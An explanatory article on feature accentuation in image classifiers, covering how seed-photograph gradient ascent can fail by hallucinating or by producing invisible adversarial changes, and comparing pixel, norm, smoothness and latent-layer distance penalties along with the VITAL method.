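# Keeping image-seeded feature optimization close to the natural image

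## What starting from a photograph changes, and the two ways it fails

Feature accentuation is a technique for finding out what an image-recognition network responds to in a particular photograph. A program measures how strongly a chosen part of the network responds to the photograph, then edits the image step by step to strengthen that response. If the edit goes well, the result still looks like a photograph, and whatever the network was responding to now stands out. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin et al., 2024) named the technique and gave a working method for it.

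A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In a classifier, the last layer's activations are called logits, and each one is the raw score for a class, such as "iguana" or "school bus". A feature is a direction v in the space of one layer's activations. If a(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in that layer, the feature's response is the number f(x) = a(x) · v. When v picks out one entry of the list, the feature is a single neuron or logit. A feature can also be a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image) or any weighted mixture of entries.

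Hamblin and colleagues' standard example is a photograph of an iguana. When they gave it to InceptionV1, a mid-2010s classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, several class logits rose at once. The usual tool for finding out what in the photograph raises each logit is a heatmap, which marks the regions that mattered but doesn't show what the network detected there. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) tested heatmaps on users and found them good enough to expose biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones. One of the two reasons he proposes is that heatmaps show "where" but not "what".

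### Gradient ascent from noise and from a photograph

The other approach is to synthesize a picture of the answer. Training a network means adjusting its weights while the images stay fixed. Gradient ascent on an image reverses the roles: the weights stay fixed and the image moves. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∇f(x), which lists, for every pixel value, how fast the response would rise if that value went up a little. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image,

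x ← x + η ∇f(x),

where η is the step size, and repeats this a hundred times or more. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) spells out, the problem is not convex. The response has many peaks and the procedure climbs only a local one, so the starting image matters a great deal.

For a long time the usual starting image was random noise. In *Inceptionism*, a Google research post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described how to get a picture of "banana" this way. They reported that plain ascent from noise did not work very well until they required the image to share some statistics with natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. The pictures could be informative. For example, their network's dumbbells came with a muscular arm attached, probably because its training images rarely or never showed a dumbbell without one. Noise starts are still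 used. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) ran them on three well-known ImageNet classifiers and interpreted the results as class prototypes, and *SALVE* (2025) combined a noise start with a smoothness penalty and random transformations.

Starting from noise gives one global picture per feature, which isn't tied to any particular input image. Different random starts can produce some variety, but according to Hamblin and colleagues they mostly converge on images that look alike. Someone who wants to know why the iguana raised the logit for "terrapin", a kind of turtle, gets a generic terrapin and has to guess how it relates to the iguana.

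Starting from a photograph, the seed image, makes the optimization a local search. The optimizer increases the feature's activation by changing the iguana photograph, so its first changes exaggerate or build on things already in the picture. Each photograph therefore gives its own result for the same feature. This dependence on the photograph is the method's appeal, but it is easily lost because nothing in the update rule ties the image to the photograph after the first step.

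Hamblin and colleagues argue that earlier attempts spread unnatural patterns over the whole picture when unconstrained, and did not visibly change it when constrained tightly enough to prevent those patterns. In their account, avoiding both failures had required either a network made robust to small pixel changes or a second, generative network to steer the image.

### Too loose: hallucinations

The first outcome is widely known as DeepDream, the name Mordvintsev and colleagues gave their code when they released it two weeks after the original post (*DeepDream*, 2015). They fed in a photograph and amplified whatever a whole layer, rather than a single feature, already responded to. This creates a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the response to birds pushes the pixels towards a bird, which raises the response further at the next step, until a detailed bird appears in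 the sky. The network had trained mostly on animals, so animals appeared everywhere. Horizons filled with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Amplifying lower layers produced strokes and simple ornament instead of objects.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, turned the same idea into a defined optimization problem and called it "caricaturization". They took the activations a(x₀) of a reference image x₀, set the negative ones to zero, and used the result as the direction to maximize. A caricature therefore exaggerates everything active in a layer at once, whereas accentuation raises one chosen feature. Caricaturization is still a precedent for accentuation because it starts the optimization from x₀ itself, while their other experiments started from noise.

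In their test on a photograph of a red fox, the damage depended on the layer. The first block of layers of VGG-M, another early classifier, only saturated the colours. The second convolutional layer brought out long straight structures, the fourth round ones, and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers at the end produced mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background where there had been no fox. The optimization already included penalties that favoured smooth images and bounded pixel values, but none for distance from the fox photograph, so a smooth extra head was barely penalized.

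Similarly, when Hamblin and colleagues started from the iguana photograph and removed their penalty on distance from the seed, the result departed far from the photograph. The optimizer will also raise features that have nothing to do with the picture. When they accentuated the logits that the iguana suppressed most, including "school bus", the image changed substantially towards the target each time. A reader who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that InceptionV1 had detected something bus-like in the lizard.

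### Too tight: changes nobody can see

The obvious remedy is to keep the image close to the seed. Two years before DeepDream, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already found out what that can lead to, though they were asking a different question. For an image x and any wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change δ that makes the network answer l:

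minimize ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) = l, with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1.

In practice they minimized a weighted sum of the size of δ and the network's error on the label l. They succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. In one demonstration AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to print them. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes two images that look identical to a person but get different outputs.

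Accentuation is uncomfortably similar to the search for adversarial examples. Both start from a photograph, increase a response and penalize distance from the photograph. An adversarial example fully satisfies the objective of raising the response while staying close. It is useless as an explanation only because people cannot see the change.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of such small changes mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. Suppose the response were exactly linear, f(x) = w · x, with all weights of the same size m. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Moving each by one grey level, 1/255, in the direction its weight favours would raise the response by 150,528 × m/255, or about 590m. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, with a typical effect of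 about 1.5m. Real networks are not linear, but Szegedy and colleagues measured a similar gap on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Gradient ascent follows the favoured direction by construction, so it finds these changes even when nobody is looking for them.

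An overly strong penalty can also fail by leaving both the picture and the response almost unchanged. Hamblin and colleagues tested the whole range of penalty strengths while pushing the iguana towards "terrapin". They subtracted from the response a penalty of λ times the distance from the seed, measured inside the network. At very small λ the image was indistinguishable from the unpenalized one, and at very large λ it was indistinguishable from the photograph. Visible, controlled change occurred only in between. Whether this middle range exists depends on other choices besides λ, several of which concern the waves that make up an image.

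### Spatial frequency, magnitude and phase

In a photograph of a picket fence with ten white pickets across its width, brightness rises and falls ten times, so the pattern's spatial frequency is ten cycles per image width. Its magnitude is the contrast between pickets and gaps. If the camera moves sideways by half the spacing between pickets, gaps appear where pickets stood. This changes the phase, which is the position of the brightness peaks, but not the frequency or magnitude.

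The Fourier transform writes any image as a sum of such waves at many frequencies and orientations, and stores each wave as a complex number z = r·e^(iφ) with magnitude r and phase φ. The slow fade of a sky is low-frequency, while gravel and film grain are high-frequency. A sharp edge, such as the outline of the iguana's back, needs waves of many frequencies whose phases line up along it. Phase therefore carries much of a picture's layout. Randomizing the phases in the iguana photograph leaves the magnitudes exactly those of a natural photograph, but turns the animal into a cloudy texture.

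This vocabulary matters because much of adversarial noise is high-frequency. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a network's activations and gradually removed the smoothness penalty. As they did, random high-frequency components came to dominate the images, and the content became harder to recognize.

### Where a constraint can act

Researchers have intervened at five points in the procedure.

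- The distance they penalize. It can be the difference between pixel values or the difference between activations in some layer, and the two disagree about which changes count as large.
- The coordinates they optimize. Pixels and Fourier coefficients can describe the same images, but a gradient step of the same size leads to a different picture in each. Nothing is forbidden here; some changes simply become easier to reach than others.
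- The set of images they allow. Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) fixes every magnitude and adjusts only the phases, which puts most images out of reach altogether. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adopts it on the ground that the result then stays within the distribution of natural images. That is too strong, since the phase-scrambled iguana meets the constraint as well.
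- The transformations they average over. If the program shifts, crops or speckles the image at random before each step, a change has to raise the response under many of these variations to survive. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the *Inceptionism* post with the idea of random shifts, which made the images sharper.
- The network itself. Training on adversarial examples makes a network's gradients easier for people to interpret, according to the earlier work that *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reviews.

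Most published recipes mix several of these, so it is hard to tell which one produced the result. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), for instance, calls a noise start "inversion" and a photograph start "accentuation", and combines phase-only coordinates, crops covering 90 to 99% of the image, two kinds of added noise and an opacity mask. The evidence also comes largely from old networks. Hamblin and colleagues did most of their work on InceptionV1 and showed examples from AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, all small convolutional classifiers by present standards.

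### What counts as natural-looking, and who decides

A result looks natural if a person would accept it as a photograph, or as a photograph with a plausible edit. Its changes form recognizable shapes or textures, and the rest of the scene stays as it was. Noise is a change in which people recognize nothing, whether it is too faint to notice or visible as grain and speckle. Hallucinations, such as the fox heads in the background, are a separate fault because they are recognizable but still spoil the picture.

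In most published comparisons, the researchers make these judgements by eye. To compare coordinates and penalty layers, Hamblin and colleagues generated each accentuation at six values of λ from 0.05 to 10 and "chose the most natural looking image" from each set. This is fairer than using one λ for everything, because each method gets its best setting. But the researchers who chose the images were also recommending one of the methods, and they report no blind rating of the comparison.

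Mahendran and Vedaldi, who call interpretability "a purely subjective attribute", showed thirteen outsiders pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong regularization (the smoothness and pixel-range penalties) and asked which one's content was easier to understand. Some regularization always beat none, and for very deep layers people clearly preferred the strong setting. The study was small and its reconstructions started from noise, so the results apply only loosely to edited photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared the images with real photographs using an objective statistic, the distribution of brightness gradients. For the deepest layers, this statistic hardly distinguished the settings, although people's preference for strong regularization was clearest there.

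## Penalizing distance in pixels

The most direct way to keep an accentuation near its seed image x₀ is to subtract a penalty for every pixel that changes. The program then maximizes

f(x) − λ‖x − x₀‖,

where ‖x − x₀‖ is the Euclidean distance, also called the L2 norm of the change: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. The penalty is zero at the photograph and grows in every direction away from it. Image-editing methods often define closeness this way, according to *Feature Accentuation*.

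Penalizing distance in pixels doesn't require optimizing in pixel coordinates. A program can adjust Fourier coefficients, compute the image from them, and measure the distance in pixels. Hamblin and colleagues did roughly that. They report using Fourier coordinates everywhere except in their comparison of coordinates, so their findings about pixel distance are separate from their findings about pixel coordinates.

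The other source of confusion is a penalty on the image itself. The objective in *SALVE* is

φ(x) − λ_L2‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x),

where φ(x) is the feature's response. The L2 term discourages large pixel values. TV(x), the total variation, measures roughness: at each pixel it takes the difference a from the neighbour below and the difference b from the neighbour to the right, computes √(a² + b²), and adds up the results over the whole image. No seed image appears in either term, and none is needed, because *SALVE* starts from noise. On a photograph, both terms would penalize the photograph. The L2 term would pull every pixel value towards zero, and the total variation term would smooth away the iguana's scales, whether or not the feature had anything to gain from it.

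### What λ controls

A simplified case helps here. For a small change δ = x − x₀, the response is roughly linear,

f(x₀ + δ) ≈ f(x₀) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient at the photograph. This is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the image moves away from the seed. The algebra is easiest with a squared penalty, where the program maximizes g · δ − λ‖δ‖². Setting the derivative g − 2λδ to zero gives

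δ = g/(2λ).

The best change is the gradient itself, scaled. Doubling λ halves the contrast of the change but leaves every speckle where it was. (The same calculation with *SALVE*'s L2 term, g · x − λ‖x‖², gives x = g/(2λ) for the whole image, and the photograph has dropped out of the answer.)

Hamblin and colleagues write the distance unsquared, which makes the behaviour more abrupt. The best direction is still the gradient g. A step of length t in that direction raises the response by t‖g‖ and adds a penalty of λt, for a net gain of t(‖g‖ − λ). If λ is larger than ‖g‖, every step lowers the objective, so the best change is zero. If λ is smaller, a longer step is always better, and the linear formula sets no limit on its length. In a real network, curvature limits the step, because the response usually climbs less steeply as the image moves. If the slope falls by c for each unit of distance,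 the best step has length (‖g‖ − λ)/c. The allowed range of pixel values also limits the change.

A real run recalculates the gradient after every step, so with a small λ the image can move far enough for the pattern to change. But the penalty is meant to keep the image close to the photograph, where the pattern is that of g. If g looks like noise, a pixel penalty can do little more than make the noise fainter or stronger.

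For ordinary networks, g usually looks like noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* attributes the noisy results of pixel-space optimization largely to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) started from photographs and ran ten steps of plain gradient ascent, without a distance penalty, on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG, and a transformer, PVT. Most of the changes to the photographs looked noisy or adversarial.

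Satkiewicz and colleagues then changed only the direction of the step. ResNet50 and VGG contain many units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. In the backward pass, each of these units either transmits the full gradient or blocks it, so a tiny change in the image can switch parts of the gradient on or off. They made this transition gradual in the backward pass only, so the network's outputs did not change. PVT needed a different modification, which ignores how the network's attention weights depend on the image. The new direction, which they call a pullback, produced sharp changes that resembled the target class, still without a penalty or smoothing.

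This fits the linear analysis well, because the look of the change followed the direction of the step. But the pullback doesn't cure accentuation. When they pushed random ImageNet photographs towards "ostrich", hallucinated necks, eyes and beaks appeared. They judged the pictures by eye. Their numerical tests, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, measure how well an explanation tracks the network's behaviour and picks out the right region, not how natural the pictures look.

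### Stripes that people see and pixel distance discounts

The gradient is noisy, and pixel distance also poorly measures what people notice. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate this second problem with three grey images.

Suppose one image is a flat grey of value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and another is a flat grey of 110. They differ by 10 at every pixel, so their root-mean-square difference (the Euclidean distance adjusted for the number of pixels) is 10. A third image has stripes that alternate between 100 and 110. Half of its pixels differ by 10 from those of either flat image and the other half match, so its distance from each is √((10² + 0²)/2) = √50 ≈ 7.07. The striped image is therefore closer in pixel distance to each flat grey than the flat greys are to each other, even though a person can easily see the stripes and may be unable to tell the flat greys apart.

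Pixel distance compares each position with the same position in the other image and ignores neighbouring pixels. It would still be 7.07 if the stripes were one pixel wide, if they were half the image wide, or if somebody had shuffled all the pixels at random. Suppose the seed contains a patch of flat grey at 105. The penalty is the same for brightening the patch by 5 as for adding stripes that go 5 up and 5 down. If the feature responds even slightly to stripes, the optimizer will add them.

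Hamblin and colleagues found that the striped image is far from both flat ones in the network's early layers, as it is for people. They suggest that early edge detectors, in networks and in human vision, boost faint differences between neighbouring pixels. They use this to explain why penalizing pixel distance and penalizing distance inside the network give different pictures. They say they tried the second penalty because they wanted the network to process the edited image much as it processes the seed.

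Pixel distance can also be large when the visible change is small. Shifting a set of one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 10, the same distance as between the two flat greys, though nobody would see a difference. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) make a related point in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, that spatial distortions can look realistic despite a large pixel distance. An accentuation that slightly moved or reshaped the iguana's outline would therefore incur a much larger penalty than one that added a faint texture over the whole background.

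### Patterns in the background

Hamblin and colleagues found such textures when they penalized pixel distance on InceptionV1. The accentuations had a visible low-contrast pattern across the entire image, most noticeably in the background, and the animal did not change meaningfully. When they measured the distance in an early layer instead, the changes concentrated on the relevant object.

They also published difference maps, which show how much each pixel changed from the original photograph. The background changes are patterned under the pixel penalty and smooth, without visible edges or texture, under the penalty inside the network. As in the grey-image example, both penalties allow some change in the background but differ in the kind of change they allow.

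The evidence is visual and comes from one network. Hamblin and colleagues show a few photographs and don't report how strong the background patterns are or how often they occur. A badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain the patterns, because in their additional examples they also used the best-looking λ for the pixel penalty.

The linear case suggests why the optimizer changes the background at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the iguana's head covers 1% of the image and the gradient has size 10 there and size 1 over the remaining 99%. With a squared penalty, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient, so the background moves a tenth as much as the head. Each pixel's contribution to the response is its gradient times its movement. In relative units, the head contributes 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, and the background contributes 0.99 × 1 × 1 = 0.99. About half of the gain comes from a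 background pattern with a tenth of the contrast, and removing that pattern would worsen the penalized objective.

### Would a different norm help?

An obvious objection is that the L2 norm is only one way to add up pixel changes. The p-norm raises the size of each change to the power p, sums, and takes the p-th root, so p = 2 is the Euclidean distance and p = 1 is the plain sum of the sizes. In the linear case, for p above 1, the best change moves pixel i in the direction of its gradient gᵢ by an amount proportional to

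|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)).

At p = 2 this is |gᵢ|, as before. At p = 1.5 it is |gᵢ|², so in the invented example each background pixel changes a hundredth as much as each head pixel, and the background's share of the gain drops from half to about 9%. As p approaches 1, the change becomes concentrated in the few pixels with the largest gradients.

The objection is partly right, since a lower p should clear much of the background. But the exponent affects only how far each pixel moves. The sign of gᵢ still determines whether the pixel gets lighter or darker. If the gradient flips sign from one pixel to the next across the iguana's head, the change will too, for every p, and the result is noise confined to the head.

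The experiments on norms come from research on adversarial attacks, where the aim is to make the network fail. Duhme and colleagues varied p from 1 to 2 on nine networks, five convolutional and four transformers, and on four image collections. To make the norms comparable, they set the size of each attack so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They then measured how sparse and smooth the changes were. Sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3, while smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4. The best compromise lay between 1.3 and 1.5, a little higher for most of the transformers than for the convolutional networks. The attack algorithm also affected the results, since two algorithms gave noticeably different sparsity at almost the same p.

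So the norm does shape the change. But at every p, all of these changes were successful adversarial attacks, and Duhme and colleagues did not test whether any of them showed people something meaningful. Changing the norm has helped more clearly on robust networks. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) preferred p = 1.5 for these networks because p = 2 spread changes over the full image and p = 1 often left colour artefacts.

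### Penalizing rough changes

A better objection is that the penalty should target roughness by applying total variation to the change, TV(x − x₀), instead of to the image. Unlike the penalties in *SALVE*, this one doesn't penalize the photograph's own texture. It also measures roughness, which pixel distance does not. In a row of 224 pixels, one-pixel stripes alternating between 100 and 110 make 223 jumps of 10, for a total variation of 2,230. If one half of the row is 100 and the other is 110, there is only one jump, and the total variation is 10.

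In the linear case, total variation has no simple solution, but a similar penalty does, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. If the program subtracts μ times that sum as well as λ‖δ‖², the best change is again the gradient g, but with each frequency component divided by 2(λ + μc), where c is larger for higher frequencies. This makes the change a blurred copy of g. Unlike λ alone, the added penalty alters the pattern, and it should remove fine speckle. Something recognizable will remain only if g already contained it.

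Work on adversarial attacks suggests that removing high frequencies doesn't remove every change that sways a network but means nothing to people. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) used the photograph to guide the smoothing, so that the change is smooth wherever the photograph is but can be rough elsewhere. The altered images were still adversarial. *SmoothFool* (2019) includes extremely smooth adversarial changes for a ResNet-18 classifying small images, although stronger smoothing made the attack less effective.

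The closest published test to an accentuation is a more recent one. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, one experiment starts from real photographs of a ladybird, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple and maximizes

f(x) − λ TV(x − x₀),

where f is the logit of a wrong class and no pixel value may move by more than ε. On ResNet50V2 the cap ε was 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, it was 0.05, or nearly 13 levels. After 30 steps the networks gave the wrong answers that the experiment was after, such as "monarch butterfly" for the ladybird, and the photographs looked practically the same. The changes are visible only in pictures that magnify them tenfold. On the transformer they form a grid or checkerboard, possibly because that network cuts the image into square patches before processing it.

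This would be a failure as an accentuation, but the experiment was meant to produce invisible changes, and the cap more or less guaranteed that on ResNet50V2. The smoothness penalty can't have contributed much, because λ was only 0.0001. If the program summed total variation over a 224 by 224 colour image, as in *SALVE*'s formula, the penalty for even the roughest change allowed by the cap would have been only about 0.4 on the scale of the logits for ResNet50V2, and about 2 for the transformer. The experiment confirms that a tight pixel limit with ordinary gradient steps produces adversarial examples on a transformer as well as on a convolutional network. It doesn't show what a much stronger smoothness penalty, with no cap, would do to an accentuation.

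## Penalizing distance inside the network

The pixel penalty fails because it penalizes a faint stripe as much as a faint brightening. Hamblin and colleagues instead run the photograph and the edited image through the first part of the network and compare their activations at a chosen layer. The penalty then depends on how much the edit changes those activations, regardless of how many pixels it changes.

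### The accentuation loss

The full objective in *Feature Accentuation* is

z* = argmax over z of f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖f_ℓ(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖.

- z is the set of Fourier coefficients that the optimizer adjusts, and F⁻¹ turns them into an image. The run starts from the coefficients of the seed image x₀.
- τ is a random transformation, such as a crop. Both images get the same one at each step.
- f_v is the response of the feature v, which earlier formulas called f.
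- f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in the penalized layer ℓ.
- The bars and λ mean the same as in the pixel penalty.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 2, 0 and 5 for the photograph and 2, 3 and 1 for the edited image. The distance is √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, so the edit is worth making only if it raises the feature's response by more than 0.5.

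The penalized layer usually differs from the layer that holds the feature. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated neurons in mixed4e, a block in the later half of InceptionV1, they penalized distance in mixed3a, a much earlier block. If ℓ is the input, f_ℓ(x) is x, and the formula reduces to the pixel penalty.

### Its origin in feature inversion

The penalty comes from a technique called feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from a layer's activations alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied it to convolutional networks the year before they published their caricatures. They recorded the activations Φ(x₀) of a reference image, started from random noise, and minimized

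‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the squared latent distance, scaled to stay roughly between 0 and 1 near the solution. R(x) penalizes rough images and extreme pixel values. It is needed because a network trained to classify may discard much of the low-level detail that makes a picture look like a photograph.

Many images can fit the same activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, call inversion an ill-posed problem for networks of this kind, although they also found surprisingly rich information about the image in deep layers. From the 1,000 numbers at the end of an AlexNet-type network, Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five different reconstructions of one photograph that were practically equivalent to the network. Several layers preserved the photograph accurately, but the range of images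 that fit the activations grew from one layer to the next.

Inversion minimizes latent distance and uses λ to weight the naturalness penalty R(x). Accentuation optimizes a different objective and uses latent distance only to restrain it, so λ weights the distance instead. Because the accentuation loss has no R(x), any naturalness in the result must come from the seed, the coordinates, the random transformations and the layer's sensitivity to unnatural changes.

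### Early, middle and late layers

Hamblin and colleagues tried the penalty at different depths in InceptionV1, from the pixels to mixed5, the last group of blocks before the logits. With the penalty in an early layer, the edits strengthened details already in the photograph that drove the logit, without spreading new features over the rest of the scene. Several early layers gave similar results.

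Penalizing distance in very deep layers produced hallucinations and distortions like those of feature inversion. According to Hamblin and colleagues, a penalty in an early layer tends to preserve pixel information, whereas one in a late layer allows larger changes but preserves the image's meaning, often including its class. For example, an iguana's outline, skin and surroundings could change considerably while the late layer still represented it as an iguana.

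For the other four networks they tried, they used a rule of thumb and set the penalty at the layer nearest to a quarter of the way through. They note that the best layer seems to depend on where the feature is in the network, but they don't report a systematic search over pairs of layers. The evidence that deep layers are worse is mostly visual. They also measured numerically whether the network processes an accentuation as it processes natural images. The choice of penalty layer had only a small effect on this measure, and the earliest layer tested (conv2d0, the first convolution) and the latest (mixed5a) both did slightly worse than the rest.

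### From free hallucination to an unchanged photograph

With the layer fixed, λ controls how far the image moves from the seed. When Hamblin and colleagues pushed the iguana towards "terrapin" at different values of λ, they recorded the final distance from the seed in the penalized layer. This distance changed only over the middle range of λ, where the picture's appearance changed too, so it is a convenient signal of when λ is having an effect.

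The flat stretch at the high end comes from the same cut-off as under the pixel penalty, but with a different gradient. Let h be the gradient of the feature's response with respect to the activations in the penalized layer. Once λ is larger than ‖h‖, no small edit increases the response by more than it increases the penalty.

So the same λ can be mild in one network and too strong in another. Hamblin and colleagues saw something like this when they accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four different logits with λ fixed at 0.1. As they replaced the trained weights in more and more layers with random ones, the penalty came to dominate and the image stopped changing. This was probably because the random weights made h smaller, though the researchers did not measure h.

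### Why the penalty changes the pattern of the edit

A linear approximation makes Hamblin and colleagues' edge-detector explanation more precise. It is an illustration worked out here, not a result from their paper.

For a small change δ to the photograph, the activations in the penalized layer change by about Jδ. J is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how fast each activation rises with each pixel value. The response changes by h · (Jδ), which means that the pixel gradient g from the previous section equals Jᵀh. With squared penalties, the two cases are:

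- Pixel penalty: maximize h · (Jδ) − λ‖δ‖². The best change is δ = Jᵀh/(2λ).
- Latent penalty: maximize h · (Jδ) − λ‖Jδ‖². The smallest change that achieves the maximum is δ = J⁺h/(2λ).

The pseudo-inverse J⁺ undoes J as far as possible. So the pixel penalty maps h back through the transpose of the early layers, while the latent penalty maps it back through their pseudo-inverse. These operations are very different when the early layers amplify some patterns more than others.

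A singular value decomposition breaks J into separate channels. In each, a pattern in the image produces a pattern in the activations, multiplied by a gain s called the singular value. Suppose faint stripes have a gain of 4, a faint overall brightening has a gain of 1, and h increases equally along the two resulting activation patterns. The pixel penalty gives stripes and brightening in the ratio 4:1, because the transpose of J multiplies each pattern by its gain. The latent penalty gives them in the ratio 1:4, because the inverse divides by the gain. The stripes account for 16/17 (about 94%) of the rise in response under the pixel penalty and half under the latent penalty.

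The latent penalty therefore restrains the changes that the early layers amplify. If adversarial noise works by exploiting this amplification, the penalty removes its advantage. The calculation also fits the patterned and smooth backgrounds in the two difference maps.

The penalty explains what kind of changes appear better than it explains where they appear. The formula allows the background to change too, but a smooth, slight shift in background brightness is hard to see. The visible edits may therefore concentrate on the animal partly because the edits elsewhere have become inconspicuous.

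The actual loss uses the unsquared norm, which gives the same direction of change in this approximation but no longer fixes its length. Other departures from the formula matter more. J describes the network only near the photograph, and a visible edit switches many units on or off, which changes J. Random crops also change J at each step.

Very small singular values cause the worst problems. A pattern with a gain of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, which would mean changing the image enormously to change the activations slightly. The linear formula becomes inaccurate long before the change gets that large. At a gain of exactly zero, the pattern affects neither the penalty nor the response, so the loss doesn't depend on how much of it the image contains.

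In practice the run usually stops before such patterns grow. The weights below are for plain gradient ascent on the squared latent objective, with a step size η chosen so that 2λη = 0.01. They are relative to h/(2λ), with h again favouring every pattern equally.

| Gain s | Pixel penalty, best change | Latent penalty, best change | Latent penalty, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
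| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 |

After 100 steps, the strongly amplified pattern has settled at its low final value, while the weakly registered one has moved only 1% of the way to its very high final value. Stopping early therefore removes much of the danger from small singular values. The numbers would differ in Hamblin and colleagues' runs, because they worked in Fourier coordinates and used the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each coordinate.

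The same algebra suggests why deep layers bring back the look of feature inversion. Under the squared latent penalty, the best activations are the photograph's own plus h/(2λ), or as close to that as an image can get, so the optimizer is performing feature inversion with a slightly shifted target. In an early layer, the few images that fit the target all resemble the photograph, but in a deep layer a great many images fit it, and they need not resemble the photograph.

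A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, while one of the deep ResNet50 layers used in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) has only 25,088 activations. Whatever the weights are, at least 125,440 independent directions of small change in the image must leave that layer's activations unaltered to first order. A penalty on distance in that layer can therefore constrain at most a sixth of the directions in which the image can change slightly. If the feature comes later in the network, the unconstrained directions can't raise its response either, so they don't produce hallucinations by themselves.

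### Staying close to many real images: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) keep the image's activations close to the statistics of a set of real images, rather than to those of a single photograph. They record how each channel's activations are distributed over 50 reference images, such as training photographs of the class. Then they optimize an image until its activations have similar distributions in several layers. They don't maximize the feature's response. Each run starts from a random image, so VITAL is not a form of accentuation.

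The program sorts each channel's values and compares them by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the generated image, and the values 2, 9 and 4 in a reference image. The largest generated value gets the largest reference value as its target, and so on down the ranks. The targets for 5, 1 and 3 are therefore 9, 2 and 4, and the mean squared difference is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6. The positions of the reference values don't affect the result. With 50 references, the program first averages their sorted lists.

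This penalty discourages the repetitive patterns that often spoil pictures optimized from noise, because a pattern that covers the image produces far more high activations than a real photograph does. For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its relevance to the neuron. Without this weighting, grass that appears in most of the photographs that activate a neuron strongly would appear in the picture too, whether or not it contributes to the neuron's activation.

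The VITAL paper compares its method with three others on ResNet50. Two raise the class logit, one in Fourier coordinates and one with MACO's fixed magnitudes. The third, DeepInversion, raises the logit and also uses feature statistics. The table gives the share of pictures that ResNet50 assigned to the intended class, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), and the share that CLIP classified correctly. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in a network's features, and lower is better. CLIP is a separate network trained to match images with text.

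| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | FID | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 35.76 | 29.90% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |

CLIP classified 69.11% of the real photographs correctly, slightly more than it did for VITAL's pictures. VITAL also worked on larger and newer networks than InceptionV1. For the transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP correctly classified 68.17% of VITAL's pictures and 3.93% of MACO's.

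People mostly agreed. In one study, 58 participants gave VITAL far more high ratings than the alternatives, and their free descriptions of its pictures were closer to the correct class. In another, 42 participants predicted how strongly parts of the network would respond to altered images. For neurons inside the network, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL's pictures and 88.89% with MACO's. For whole classes, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL's and DeepInversion's. This second study covered only four classes and nine inner neurons.

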